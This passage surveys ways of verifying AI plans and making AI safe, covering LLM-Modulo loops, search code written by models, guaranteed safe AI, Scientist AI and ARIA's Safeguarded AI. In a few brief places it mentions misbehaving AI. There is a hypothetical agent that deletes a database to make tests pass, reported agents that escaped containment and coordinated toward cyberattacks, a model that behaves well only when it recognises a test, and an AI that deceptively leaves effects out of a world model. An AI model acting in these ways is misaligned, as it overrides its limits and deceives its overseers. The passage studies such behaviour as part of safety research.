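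Kambhampati and colleagues set out the first design in a 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. The claim that LLMs can't plan has not held up well, since the group's own tests soon found that OpenAI's o1 planned far better than earlier models. But the case for a verifier doesn't depend on models being bad at planning, because even if a model gets 98% of its plans right, its users still don't know which 2% are wrong.

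### The LLM-Modulo loop

The name alludes to satisfiability modulo theories, a technique in which a general logic solver proposes solutions and specialised programs check them. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the loop on four scheduling tasks. In one of their examples, a traveller in Washington wants three days in Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400. The loop then runs as follows:

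1. **Proposal.** A program sends the model the request, along with lists of flights, rooms, restaurants and attractions. The model writes an itinerary.
2. **Reformatting.** The checking programs need the plan in a fixed format. Here the model writes in that format directly, and a program rejects anything it can't read. In other versions, a model converts a free-form plan into whatever format each checker needs.
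3. **Criticism.** Several programs, called critics, each check one kind of constraint, such as the budget.
4. **Feedback.** If any critic objects, a controller program puts the objections into a new prompt together with the rejected plan. In the example, the room had a minimum-stay rule that the trip broke, and the breakfast on day 3 was not in the data.
5. **New proposal.** The model writes a revised plan, and the loop repeats until every critic accepts or the budget runs out. The budget here was ten rounds.

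Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish hard critics, which check correctness, from soft critics, which judge things like style or the user's preferences. A soft critic can be another language model. A hard critic must be sound, and for PDDL problems it can be a plan validator.

Like any generate-and-test design, the loop is sound if its verifier is, because it returns a plan only after every hard critic has accepted it. The only other requirements are that the model cannot alter the critics and that the loop returns exactly the plan they checked. The second requirement matters when a model reformats the plan for the critics. A reformatting mistake would mean that they checked a different plan from the original, so the safe choice is to return the reformatted version.

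The guarantee covers only what the critics check. In Gundawar and colleagues' Meeting Planning task, the aim is to meet as many friends as possible, but the critic they describe checks only whether each meeting is feasible. A plan to meet one friend would pass even if there was time for five. A critic can also reject correct answers and still be sound. The checking code that came with the Calendar Scheduling task did this because it assumed that each problem had one right answer, though some had several. Gundawar and colleagues corrected the code.

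Completeness still depends on the model's proposals. In an early experiment reported by Kambhampati and colleagues, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the same problems by renaming the actions and objects, it solved only about 10%. The validator was just as reliable in both cases, but the model rarely proposed a workable plan for the disguised problems. The loop also can't show that a problem has no solution, because it runs out of rounds both when no solution exists and when the model fails to find one that does.

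### How far repeated tries can go

Suppose that a model solves a given problem with probability p on each try, that the tries are independent, and that the verifier accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p tries on average. When p is 10%, the chance of at least one success is about 65% in ten tries and about 99% in 44. If p is zero, no number of tries will help.

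Real tries are seldom independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Problems also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of its first tries. If it has a 20% chance on every problem, ten independent tries per problem will solve 89% of them. If it has a 40% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, ten tries will solve just under 50%. Uneven difficulty always lowers the result, so putting an average success rate into the formula gives an upper limit on what independent tries can achieve.

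A sound verifier makes extra tries safe. A learned verifier can accept wrong answers, and *Verify to Amplify* (2026) bounds the chance of a wrong output by the chance that the verifier wrongly accepts something.

Verified software usually takes several stages, and Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, extend the arithmetic to four of them. The model has to write the code, get it to compile, find the loop invariants (facts that stay true each time a loop repeats, which the proof needs) and pass a final check by an automatic solver. Each try at a stage succeeds with probability δ. After a failure, the system repeats that stage and keeps what it has already passed. One stage takes 1/δ tries on average, so all four take

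4/δ.

If δ is 0.5, that is 8 tries on average. The average would be 30 if every failure sent the system back to the beginning, which is a good argument for checking work in stages. Bhat, Chanda and colleagues, including Kambhampati, point out in *interwhen* that LLM-Modulo checks only the final answer. They propose monitors that run while the model is still reasoning.

The 4/δ result assumes that δ is above zero, is the same at every stage and doesn't depend on earlier failures. A model that misinterprets a loop may fail at that stage forever, violating all three assumptions. Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90,000 trials matched the theory closely, but these trials used random draws from the same formula instead of a language model, so they were almost certain to match.

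Another of the paper's results is wrong. Dantas and colleagues state that the chance of needing more than k tries is at most a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ. With δ at 0.5 and k at 20, their bound is at most about 0.0008%, but the true chance under their assumptions is about 0.13%. Engineers who set time limits from this bound would cut off far more runs than they expected.

### A reasoning model with a verifier

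In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) put o1-preview, the first public version of o1, in a loop with sound verifiers. They used their five hardest sets of problems, including 110 Blocksworld problems that have up to 20 blocks and need at least 20 actions each. They allowed up to ten rounds, but stopped sooner if accuracy levelled off or the cost grew too high. The last column below gives the most that the same number of independent tries could achieve, calculated by applying the formula to the model's success rate without a verifier.

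| Task | Alone | With verifier | Rounds | Cost alone | Cost with verifier | Ceiling for independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Blocksworld (110 problems) | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 | $52 | $139 | 85% |
| Sokoban (55) | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | $43 | $203 | 61% |
| Hard graph colouring (50) | 64% | 94% | 10 | $27 | $56 | over 99.9% |
| Travel planning (180) | 10% | 65% | 10 | $68 | $432 | 65% |
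| Trips through ten cities (200) | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | $131 | $535 | 15% |

The verifier also changes what happens on the problems the system fails to solve. On hard Blocksworld, the model alone gave no valid plan for 84 of the 110 problems, and nothing in its output separated those failures from the 26 successes. With the verifier, the system returned 108 valid plans and no plan for the other two.

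The Blocksworld result also suggests that the model used the feedback. The loop solved 98.2% of the problems, while seven independent tries at a 23.6% success rate would solve at most 1 − 0.764⁷, or about 85%. If the first answer doesn't count as one of the seven rounds, there were eight tries and the maximum is 88%. This isn't conclusive, because 110 problems give only a rough estimate of the one-try success rate. If the true rate were 32%, which is plausible, seven independent tries could solve up to 93%.

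On the other four tasks, the results are near or below the ceiling, so repeated tries alone might explain them. A smaller model, o1-mini, provides better evidence on travel planning, where it went from 1.7% to 41% in ten rounds, while independent tries would have solved at most about 15%. On Sokoban, though, it barely improved, from 10.9% to 12.7% in four rounds. OpenAI hid the reasoning traces, so Valmeekam and colleagues could not find out how the models used the feedback.

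Gundawar and colleagues tested the feedback more directly, using GPT-4o-mini on Calendar Scheduling. The model did consistently worse when told only that the proposed time didn't work than when given the critics' objections. Giving it just the first objection worked about as well as giving it all of them. Asking for several candidates in each round helped more than any change to the feedback, raising accuracy after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%. If a loop often fails because the model never proposes the right plan, a wider range of proposals may help more than better criticism.

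### Using the model to write the problem

Instead of proposing plans, a model can translate the problem and leave the planning to a conventional program. This design, introduced in 2023, goes by the name LLM+P. Someone describes a problem in ordinary language, and the model writes it in PDDL. For the three blocks discussed earlier, with C on A and B beside them, the result would look like this:

```
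(:init (ontable a) (ontable b) (on c a)
       (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

A classical planner then searches for a plan, and the model can put the result back into ordinary language. In Valmeekam and colleagues' tests, the classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 standard Blocksworld problems, taking 0.12 seconds per problem on a personal computer. o1-preview averaged 40 seconds and failed to solve some of them.

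If the planner is sound and complete, so is this design for the problem as translated. But suppose the model's translation omits that C is on A and lists all three blocks as clear and on the table. The planner will then return the four-action plan that begins by stacking B on C. That plan is correct for the translated problem but fails with the real blocks.

Kambhampati and colleagues think LLM+P wastes most of what language models can do by reducing them to "glorified translators". LLM+P is also limited by its planner, because the problem has to fit the planner's language and the search may take too long. In LLM-Modulo, by contrast, an engineer can handle a new kind of constraint by adding another critic without changing the rest of the system.

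### Using the model to write the search

Katz's group also wants a conventional algorithm to do the search, but has the model write two short functions for it in ordinary code. The successor function lists every state reachable from a given state in one legal move, and the goal test checks whether a state is a solution. With only these two functions and a starting state, breadth-first search can solve any problem of that type without calling the model again.

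Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency*, tried this on the Game of 24. A state is the list of numbers that remain. With four numbers there are six pairs to choose from and six ways to combine each pair (one sum, one product, two differences and two quotients), which makes 36 successors. Each of these has 18 successors, and each of those has 6. The whole search therefore covers at most

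1 + 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,573 states,

which a computer can examine in milliseconds.

The open model DeepSeek-Coder wrote the functions. Its first goal test checked only whether the first number in the list was 24, so it would have accepted the list 24, 1, in which the player still has a number to use. The user asked how many numbers a finished game should have left, and the model corrected the code. The researchers generated five successor functions and ran each on 1,362 puzzles. Every version solved the 1,361 puzzles that have a solution and correctly reported that the remaining one has none. The fastest version took 3.6 seconds for the entire set. The slowest took 6.9 seconds, about as long as a single call to GPT-4, whereas Tree of Thoughts could need 60 calls for one puzzle.

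Cao, Katz and colleagues, in *Automating Thought of Search*, define exactly what the two functions must do:

- A goal test is sound if it rejects every state that is not a goal, and complete if it accepts every state that is.
- A successor function is sound if every move it lists is legal, and complete if it lists every legal move.

If both functions are sound, every solution that breadth-first search finds is correct. If both are also complete, the search will find a solution whenever one exists, and a search that ends without finding one proves that the puzzle has no solution. LLM-Modulo can't provide such a proof. The search's guarantees hold only if the code, which a model wrote, is correct.

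Even the corrected goal test for the Game of 24 is sound for the usual game, with starting numbers from 1 to 13, but not for a version with larger numbers. Computers make small rounding errors in division, so the function accepts any final number within 0.001 of 24. No wrong result comes that close in the usual game, but with larger numbers the function would accept 24 + 1/(40 × 50), which is 24.0005. Finding this out takes a short mathematical argument, and the 1,362 test puzzles would not have revealed it.

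Cao and colleagues' system, AutoToS, replaces the human helper with automatic tests. It first runs the goal test on a few states with known answers. It then runs a search on a few small problems and checks for obvious mistakes, such as a move in the Game of 24 that doesn't reduce the count of numbers by exactly one. Finally, it checks whether the successor function lists some moves known to be legal. Whenever a test fails, the system sends the model the failing case and prompts it to explain the mistake and rewrite the function.

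With GPT-4o, the system averaged between two and six calls to the model for each of five kinds of problem. The finished code solved every test problem in four of them and an average of 93% in the fifth, Sokoban.

Several models wrote Blocksworld code for unstacking a block that checked whether the block was clear but not whether the hand was empty. If the hand already held a block, the new block replaced it and the old one disappeared from the problem. Feedback often fixed this bug. Llama 3.1 405B's Blocksworld code passed all the tests but solved only 86% of the problems on average. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that passing tests guarantees neither soundness nor completeness, and their system checks every solution independently before accepting it.

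That final check makes AutoToS sound for the same reason that LLM-Modulo is sound. It doesn't guarantee completeness, because a validator can reject a bad plan but can't detect that the search has missed a good one. To establish completeness, someone has to prove that the successor function leaves nothing out. The proof only has to cover a page of code, which is easier to inspect than a language model.

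### Training as compiled verification

Supporters of external verification explain why reasoning models improved so much without a verifier at inference time by arguing that the models had one during training. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) discusses generate-and-test with a sound verifier alongside further training on reasoning traces. An LLM-Modulo loop uses two of the three ideas that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls central to training models to reason, since it generates several attempts and evaluates them with an external signal. The loop then returns the accepted answer and leaves the model unchanged, whereas training changes the model.

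On this account, reinforcement learning compiles the verifier's signal into the generator, much as a programmer compiles a program once so that it runs faster afterwards. When a model trains on Blocksworld with a validator, the validator rejects any plan in which the hand picks up a block that isn't clear. Training makes such plans less likely until the model writes few of them, though the rule never enters the model as a rule. The model keeps this skill without the validator, but it still writes some invalid plans. In terms of the formula, training raises p, but without the validator it is no longer safe to try again.

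This seems right about where the guarantee goes, but it may not fully explain the skill. A compiled program does exactly what the original did, while a trained model may do well on problems that no verifier ever scored, or badly on problems very similar to those it was trained on.

The account also explains why training and verification work well together. If training raises p, the chance that a try succeeds, from 10% to 80%, the average number of tries falls from 10 to 1.25, and a verifier at the end restores soundness. Kambhampati and colleagues add that plans from a verified loop make better training data than unchecked ones.

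One possible conflict comes from the debate over pass@k. If training raises success on a single try but not over many tries, a concern that Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) also discuss, it would make a loop faster but would not help it solve more problems in the end. The o1 results can't settle this because nobody outside OpenAI could test the model before its reinforcement learning.

### The price of checking

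Running the loop on travel planning cost over six times as much as asking o1-preview once, but its cost per valid plan was slightly lower, at $3.69 against $3.79 for the model alone. The loop was also cheaper per valid plan on hard Blocksworld, at $1.29 against $2.00, but more expensive on Sokoban, at $8.47 against $6.13. These figures exclude the work of checking which of the unaided model's plans were valid, which someone would have to do before using them.

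Valmeekam and colleagues also recommend trying a cheaper model. On Calendar Scheduling, o1-mini alone solved 94% of the problems for $2.70. GPT-4o-mini, in a loop of up to 50 rounds, solved 97% for $2.48, and the verifier had checked every answer the loop returned. These are 2024 prices and models, but the comparison will matter as long as stronger models cost more to run.

According to *Thought of Search*, the objection about computation applies more strongly to the rival methods, which call a model throughout the search. On the four kinds of problem the paper covers, they needed hundreds of thousands of calls and were much less accurate. Katz and colleagues' own method needed a few calls for each kind of problem, however many problems there were.

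It is harder to explain why anyone should use a language model at all when a classical planner solves the same problems almost instantly. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that where a planner works, it can use orders of magnitude less computation, but they argue that many practical problems can't be expressed in any planner's language. They compare LLM-Modulo to mission planning at NASA, where specialists each examine a plan from their own point of view and report that they have no objection.

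The comparison is helpful, but it also shows a drawback of the extra flexibility. A planner's guarantee covers a complete formal description of the problem, while a set of "no objection" reports covers only what the specialists thought to examine. A plan can therefore pass every specialist's review and still fail for a reason that none of them was responsible for checking.

### Problems without a sound verifier

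Nobody has a program that can determine whether an essay is insightful or a business strategy is wise. Supporters of the learned view can fairly say that a method that requires a sound verifier has little to offer on such questions, and people ask language models many of them.

Kambhampati and colleagues reply that most tasks have some parts that a program can check. For a travel plan, hard critics can check that it stays within the budget and uses flights that exist, while a language model or a person judges matters of taste, such as whether the trip would be enjoyable. If a task has no formal description, a simulator may serve as the critic. Kambhampati and colleagues promise formal guarantees only "where possible".

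They also suggest that models can help build the missing verifiers. A model drafts the description of a domain, such as the preconditions and effects of each action, and an expert corrects it. The expert does this once per domain instead of once per plan, so the effort is worthwhile if people need many plans. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write critics for their scheduling tasks and found that, after minor fixes, these worked as well as the ones that came with the benchmarks.

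The reply is convincing for tasks whose core a program can check, and these are more common than they might seem. It doesn't help when nobody can formalise what makes an answer correct. A medical diagnosis, for example, can satisfy every rule that a program checks and still be wrong. Model-written critics also raise the same problem as model-written search code, since agreeing with existing critics on test cases doesn't prove that they are sound. Someone still has to read the critic and show that it never accepts a bad plan.

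## The view that the whole system needs a proof of safety

A verifier that checks only the finished answer can't detect harm done while the model was producing it, or harm that comes from using it. That hardly matters for a Game of 24, but many language models now work as agents, which run commands, send messages and change files while they reason. Suppose someone asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the customer database because one test fails whenever the database is full. A verifier that only runs the tests will accept the result.

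*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that a safety guarantee must cover a system's effects on the world, and calls the family of approaches that aim for such a guarantee "guaranteed safe AI". Bengio, one of the paper's 17 authors, has since described recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks (*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, 2026).

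Supporters of this view mainly object to relying on tests for safety. Users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. Attackers look for the failures that testers missed, and a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Measured success rates also stop applying when conditions change. For example, other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, so a million miles without a failure would not show how safe the cars will be later.

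Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to become safer the way bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a little optimistic, since engineers can calculate the load on a bridge much more easily than the effects of an agent that interacts with people.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

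The framework has three parts. A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A **safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A **verifier** establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model and produces a certificate that others can check.

Blocksworld has simple versions of all three. The preconditions and effects of each action are the world model, the goal is the specification and the plan validator is the verifier. Outside such toy domains, the world model also has to express uncertainty. It uses probabilities where they are available and otherwise gives a set of possibilities, all of which the verifier must consider. Unlike the scores that developers usually train AI to maximise, the specification must be something a system can satisfy completely, after which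 optimising further brings no benefit.

Self-driving cars are one of the paper's examples, and invented numbers can show how the framework would handle a single action. A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 40 metres behind another car moving at the same speed. Its AI controller proposes holding that speed for one more second.

1. According to the world model, the car ahead may brake at any rate up to 8 m/s², and our car's brakes can slow it by at least 6 m/s².
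2. The specification requires that the cars never touch.
3. The verifier considers the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can right away, while ours holds its speed for a second and then brakes. The car ahead travels 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres before it stops. Ours travels 20 + 20²/(2 × 6), or about 53 metres. A gap of just over 28 metres is therefore enough.
4. Since the gap is 40 metres, the verifier issues a certificate and the car holds its speed. If another car had pulled in 25 metres ahead, the verifier would have refused, and a simple backup controller would have braked.

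The verifier does not examine the internals of the AI controller, which could be any neural network. It repeats the check every second and approves only if the backup would still have enough room to stop the car later.

The certificate guarantees safety only if the world model is accurate. On a wet road, where the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the car would need a gap of 45 metres, and the proof for 40 metres would not show that it is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that compares the model with what is happening and switches to the backup when they disagree. The backup is needed because switching the AI off would leave a moving car with nothing to bring it to a safe stop.

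They also give a formula for the remaining doubt. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

that the system will meet its specification in reality. With one-second steps and an ε of one in a million, this comes to 99.6% for an hour of driving. For a thousand hours it is less than 3%. That doesn't mean that a crash is likely, since a wrong model need not lead to one, but the proof no longer offers much reassurance. Long guarantees need extraordinarily accurate models. One way round this is to certify a system for a short period and make it switch to a safe mode unless it passes again.

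### Grades of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Each of the three parts has its own scale, so level 5 on one does not correspond to level 5 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
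| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models people have made | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
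| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same, concentrated where failures seem likely |
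| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier is at level 8 or above. Much of today's safety testing, including automated attacks on a model, falls between levels 1 and 5.

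The requirements in the other two columns are less strict. A system can combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a rougher one of the people around it, and narrow specifications can be very useful. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, or that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, doesn't require a general definition of harm. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on almost anything.

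### What an untrusted model may write

In an LLM-Modulo loop, the language model proposes answers. Here it may also write the controller, the proof and even the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing the world model as a probabilistic program, which is one that includes random choices. People can read such a program and run it to see what it predicts.

Proponents of this view prefer a proof of safety for the whole system to working out what is going on inside the AI that acts, because the rules of a domain are often simpler than skill in it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can explain how to play it well in that space. The proponents leave open whether rules are simpler than skill in every domain.

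The proof requires the least trust. Finding one may take an enormous search, but a few hundred lines of code can check it, so people need to understand only those lines to trust the proof. Suppose a heating controller halves the difference between a room's temperature and its target every minute, while draughts and sunshine can shift the temperature by up to 1 degree in that time. We want to prove that the room will never be more than 5 degrees off. No finite number of simulations can prove this, but we can prove it using a tighter bound of 2 degrees. If the room is within 2 degrees of the target now, it will be within 2/2 + 1 = 2 degrees a minute later, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that.

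For a power grid controlled by a neural network, the certificate would be a complicated function instead of a single number, and another neural network might have to learn it. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, relies on the same division of labour, in which AI does the hard search and the checker stays small and trusted.

No such checker exists for the world model and the specification, because their accuracy depends on the real world and on what people want. If an AI writes them, people have to audit them. A careless or deceptive AI could leave out an important effect, and every later proof would still pass the check. Ammann accepts that how much AI can help people still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

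Dalrymple and colleagues would reduce the risk from the proof-writing AI by teaching it only mathematics and computer science and allowing it only to add proved facts to a library. This seems workable for proofs, but an AI that writes models of traffic or disease has to know about the world.

### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that building AI to provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood, and cheap, reliable hardware can check its proofs. People could therefore demand a safety proof for every action an AI recommends, even if they don't understand how the AI works.

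They also hope to replace much of the black box with ordinary code. Researchers would use mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network compute, to extract the algorithm a network has learned, then rewrite it as code and verify the code.

The plan extends to hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips they run on. Sensors, memory and processors would come with physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications, along with a protocol guaranteed to reveal tampering. Engineers would then build larger systems from these parts and verify those systems in turn.

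The argument about falsehoods is correct, provided that the logic is consistent and the checker works. But being unable to prove a falsehood limits what an AI can do only where a proof is required. An AI that finds one unprotected laboratory doesn't need to prove anything. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote, is more modest. It allows that other routes to a guarantee may exist, and recommends a portfolio of methods that includes ordinary testing.

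### Scientist AI

Bengio's approach, called Scientist AI, aims for well-calibrated probabilities instead of proofs. If a calibrated system estimates a 1% chance of harm for each of many actions, about 1% of them will cause harm. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI.

LawZero starts from the idea that an AI could understand the world deeply without having preferences about what happens in it, just as a scientific theory describes events but has no preferences about them. Its proposed Scientist AI would explain and predict without pursuing goals, and could serve as a guardrail by estimating the risk of actions that another AI proposes.

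Dalrymple and colleagues describe the statistical method behind an earlier version of the idea. The system keeps many theories T of how the world works, and weights each by its probability given the data. The risk of an action is then

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(T | data) × P(harm | action, T),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose that there are three, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and that they put the chance of harm at zero, 1% and 50%. The total is 0 + 0.0009 + 0.005, or about 0.6%. A system that trusted only its best theory would see no risk at all. Here the least likely theory contributes most of the risk, and a guardrail with a limit of 0.1% would block the action.

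Real problems have far too many theories to add up, so a neural network has to learn to sample them in roughly the right proportions. Its samples should approach the correct ones as the network gets larger and trains for longer, but any given estimate may still be off. Further sampling can help measure by how much. A certificate like the one for the heating controller avoids this estimation error, but someone must first settle on a world model. Bengio's method is more useful where nobody knows which model is right.

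LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports a further CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero also has a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that watches other models and can block them. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, and it need not be a proof that a computer can check. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing power for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale, so the full system was evidently still under development.

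### Why faster AI might help

An obvious objection to this view is the labor it requires. Engineers spent about 27 person-years verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. But most of that work went into finding proofs, and AI is getting good at that. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published in SoTA Letters, Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which off-the-shelf models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026, the team behind Lean used general-purpose AI to port zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean. They also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

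Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with specifications too, by proposing them, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates conflict. People would then have to judge a few revealing examples instead of pages of logic. Much of the work should also only need doing once, since developers can reuse a good specification and the tools for checking it with each new AI system.

Dalrymple and colleagues' most interesting argument answers the possible objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if the relevant parts of the world were predictable. So if AI becomes that dangerous, good enough models must be possible. This is a persuasive argument that such models can exist, but it gives less reason to think that people could read them, which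 an audit would require.

### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme to build tools for this framework. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to use that success to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. Work on applications was under way by April 2025, when the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would develop methods for quantitative safety guarantees.

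ARIA has since dropped two large parts of the plan. In late 2025 it cancelled the strand that would have trained specialised AI models. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. He would more likely than not have selected no team. The £18 million set aside for the strand went into tools.

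ARIA then cancelled the second phase of applications in physical systems, though the first-phase projects could finish. One of those teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. The second phase was meant to show a much safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service. This plan was based on the assumption that the riskiest models might never become openly available, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that rapid progress has proved this wrong. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

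Progress in AI has made proofs easier to produce, but it has also weakened the plan, because a gatekeeper offers little protection from someone who can download a capable model and run it without one. The programme now aims to make society harder to attack, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

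Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because its world models can be small. For a verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as a test case, engineers have to describe what data can arrive and what an attacker can do, but they don't need a theory of human behaviour. As a precedent, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA between 2012 and 2017 produced verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers could not break.

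The planned tools include a shared language for world models and specifications, and a database that many AI agents can use at once. The database would store a theorem only after checking a proof supplied by the agent. Dalrymple also expects AI companies to train models with these tools, since a model can cheat on a set of tests much more easily than on a proof that covers every case. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and in December 2026 ARIA was still building and testing the toolkit.

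## Does learned deliberation hold up on longer and unfamiliar problems?

A model that relies on learned deliberation alone, without a verifier or safety proof, has to avoid mistakes or repair them itself, and long problems give it more chances to go wrong. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks this makes the approach hopeless. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he said in September 2025 that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", referring to models that choose each token from the text so far.

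### How errors compound

A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always err"), reproduces the argument in LeCun's own words. Let e be the probability that a token leaves the "tree" of correct answers, so that nothing the model writes afterwards can make the answer right. If every token carries the same independent risk, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

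If e, the chance that each token makes the answer wrong, is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. Reducing e to 0.01% makes the 1,000-token answer correct 90% of the time, but an answer of 100,000 tokens is still almost certain to fail. LeCun concludes that training can reduce the problem but can't remove it.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to reach a more hopeful conclusion. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can complete with probability s has about

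ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For a 50% chance of success, this is 69 steps when p is 99%, 693 when p is 99.9% and 6,931 when p is 99.99%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show up on a test of short questions, yet it allows tasks ten times as long.

Both conclusions assume that the risk of failure is constant, that failures are independent and that the model never recovers from a failure. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems meet these conditions. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a similar decline, but only by assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

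Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing any reasoning, even the best model in this experiment made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

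Earlier errors also made later ones more likely. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the record of previous turns, the lower accuracy was at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness. LeCun's formula underestimates this risk because it treats each failure as independent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes the effect with a failure rate that grows like q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate at the first step, t is the step number and c is the influence of earlier errors. If q is 0.1% and c is 1%, the rate has nearly tripled by step 100. These numbers are only an illustration, because the paper doesn't fit its formula to data.

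With reasoning switched on, however, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history full of wrong answers as after a correct one. This may be because their reasoning traces did not refer back to their earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, that would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. Addition is a fairly forgiving test, though, because a model can add the numbers in any order.

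The risk also varies from token to token. After "the capital of", a model can hardly go wrong with the grammar but may well choose the wrong country. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore use two error rates, one for a small number k of key tokens and a much lower one for the rest:

(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

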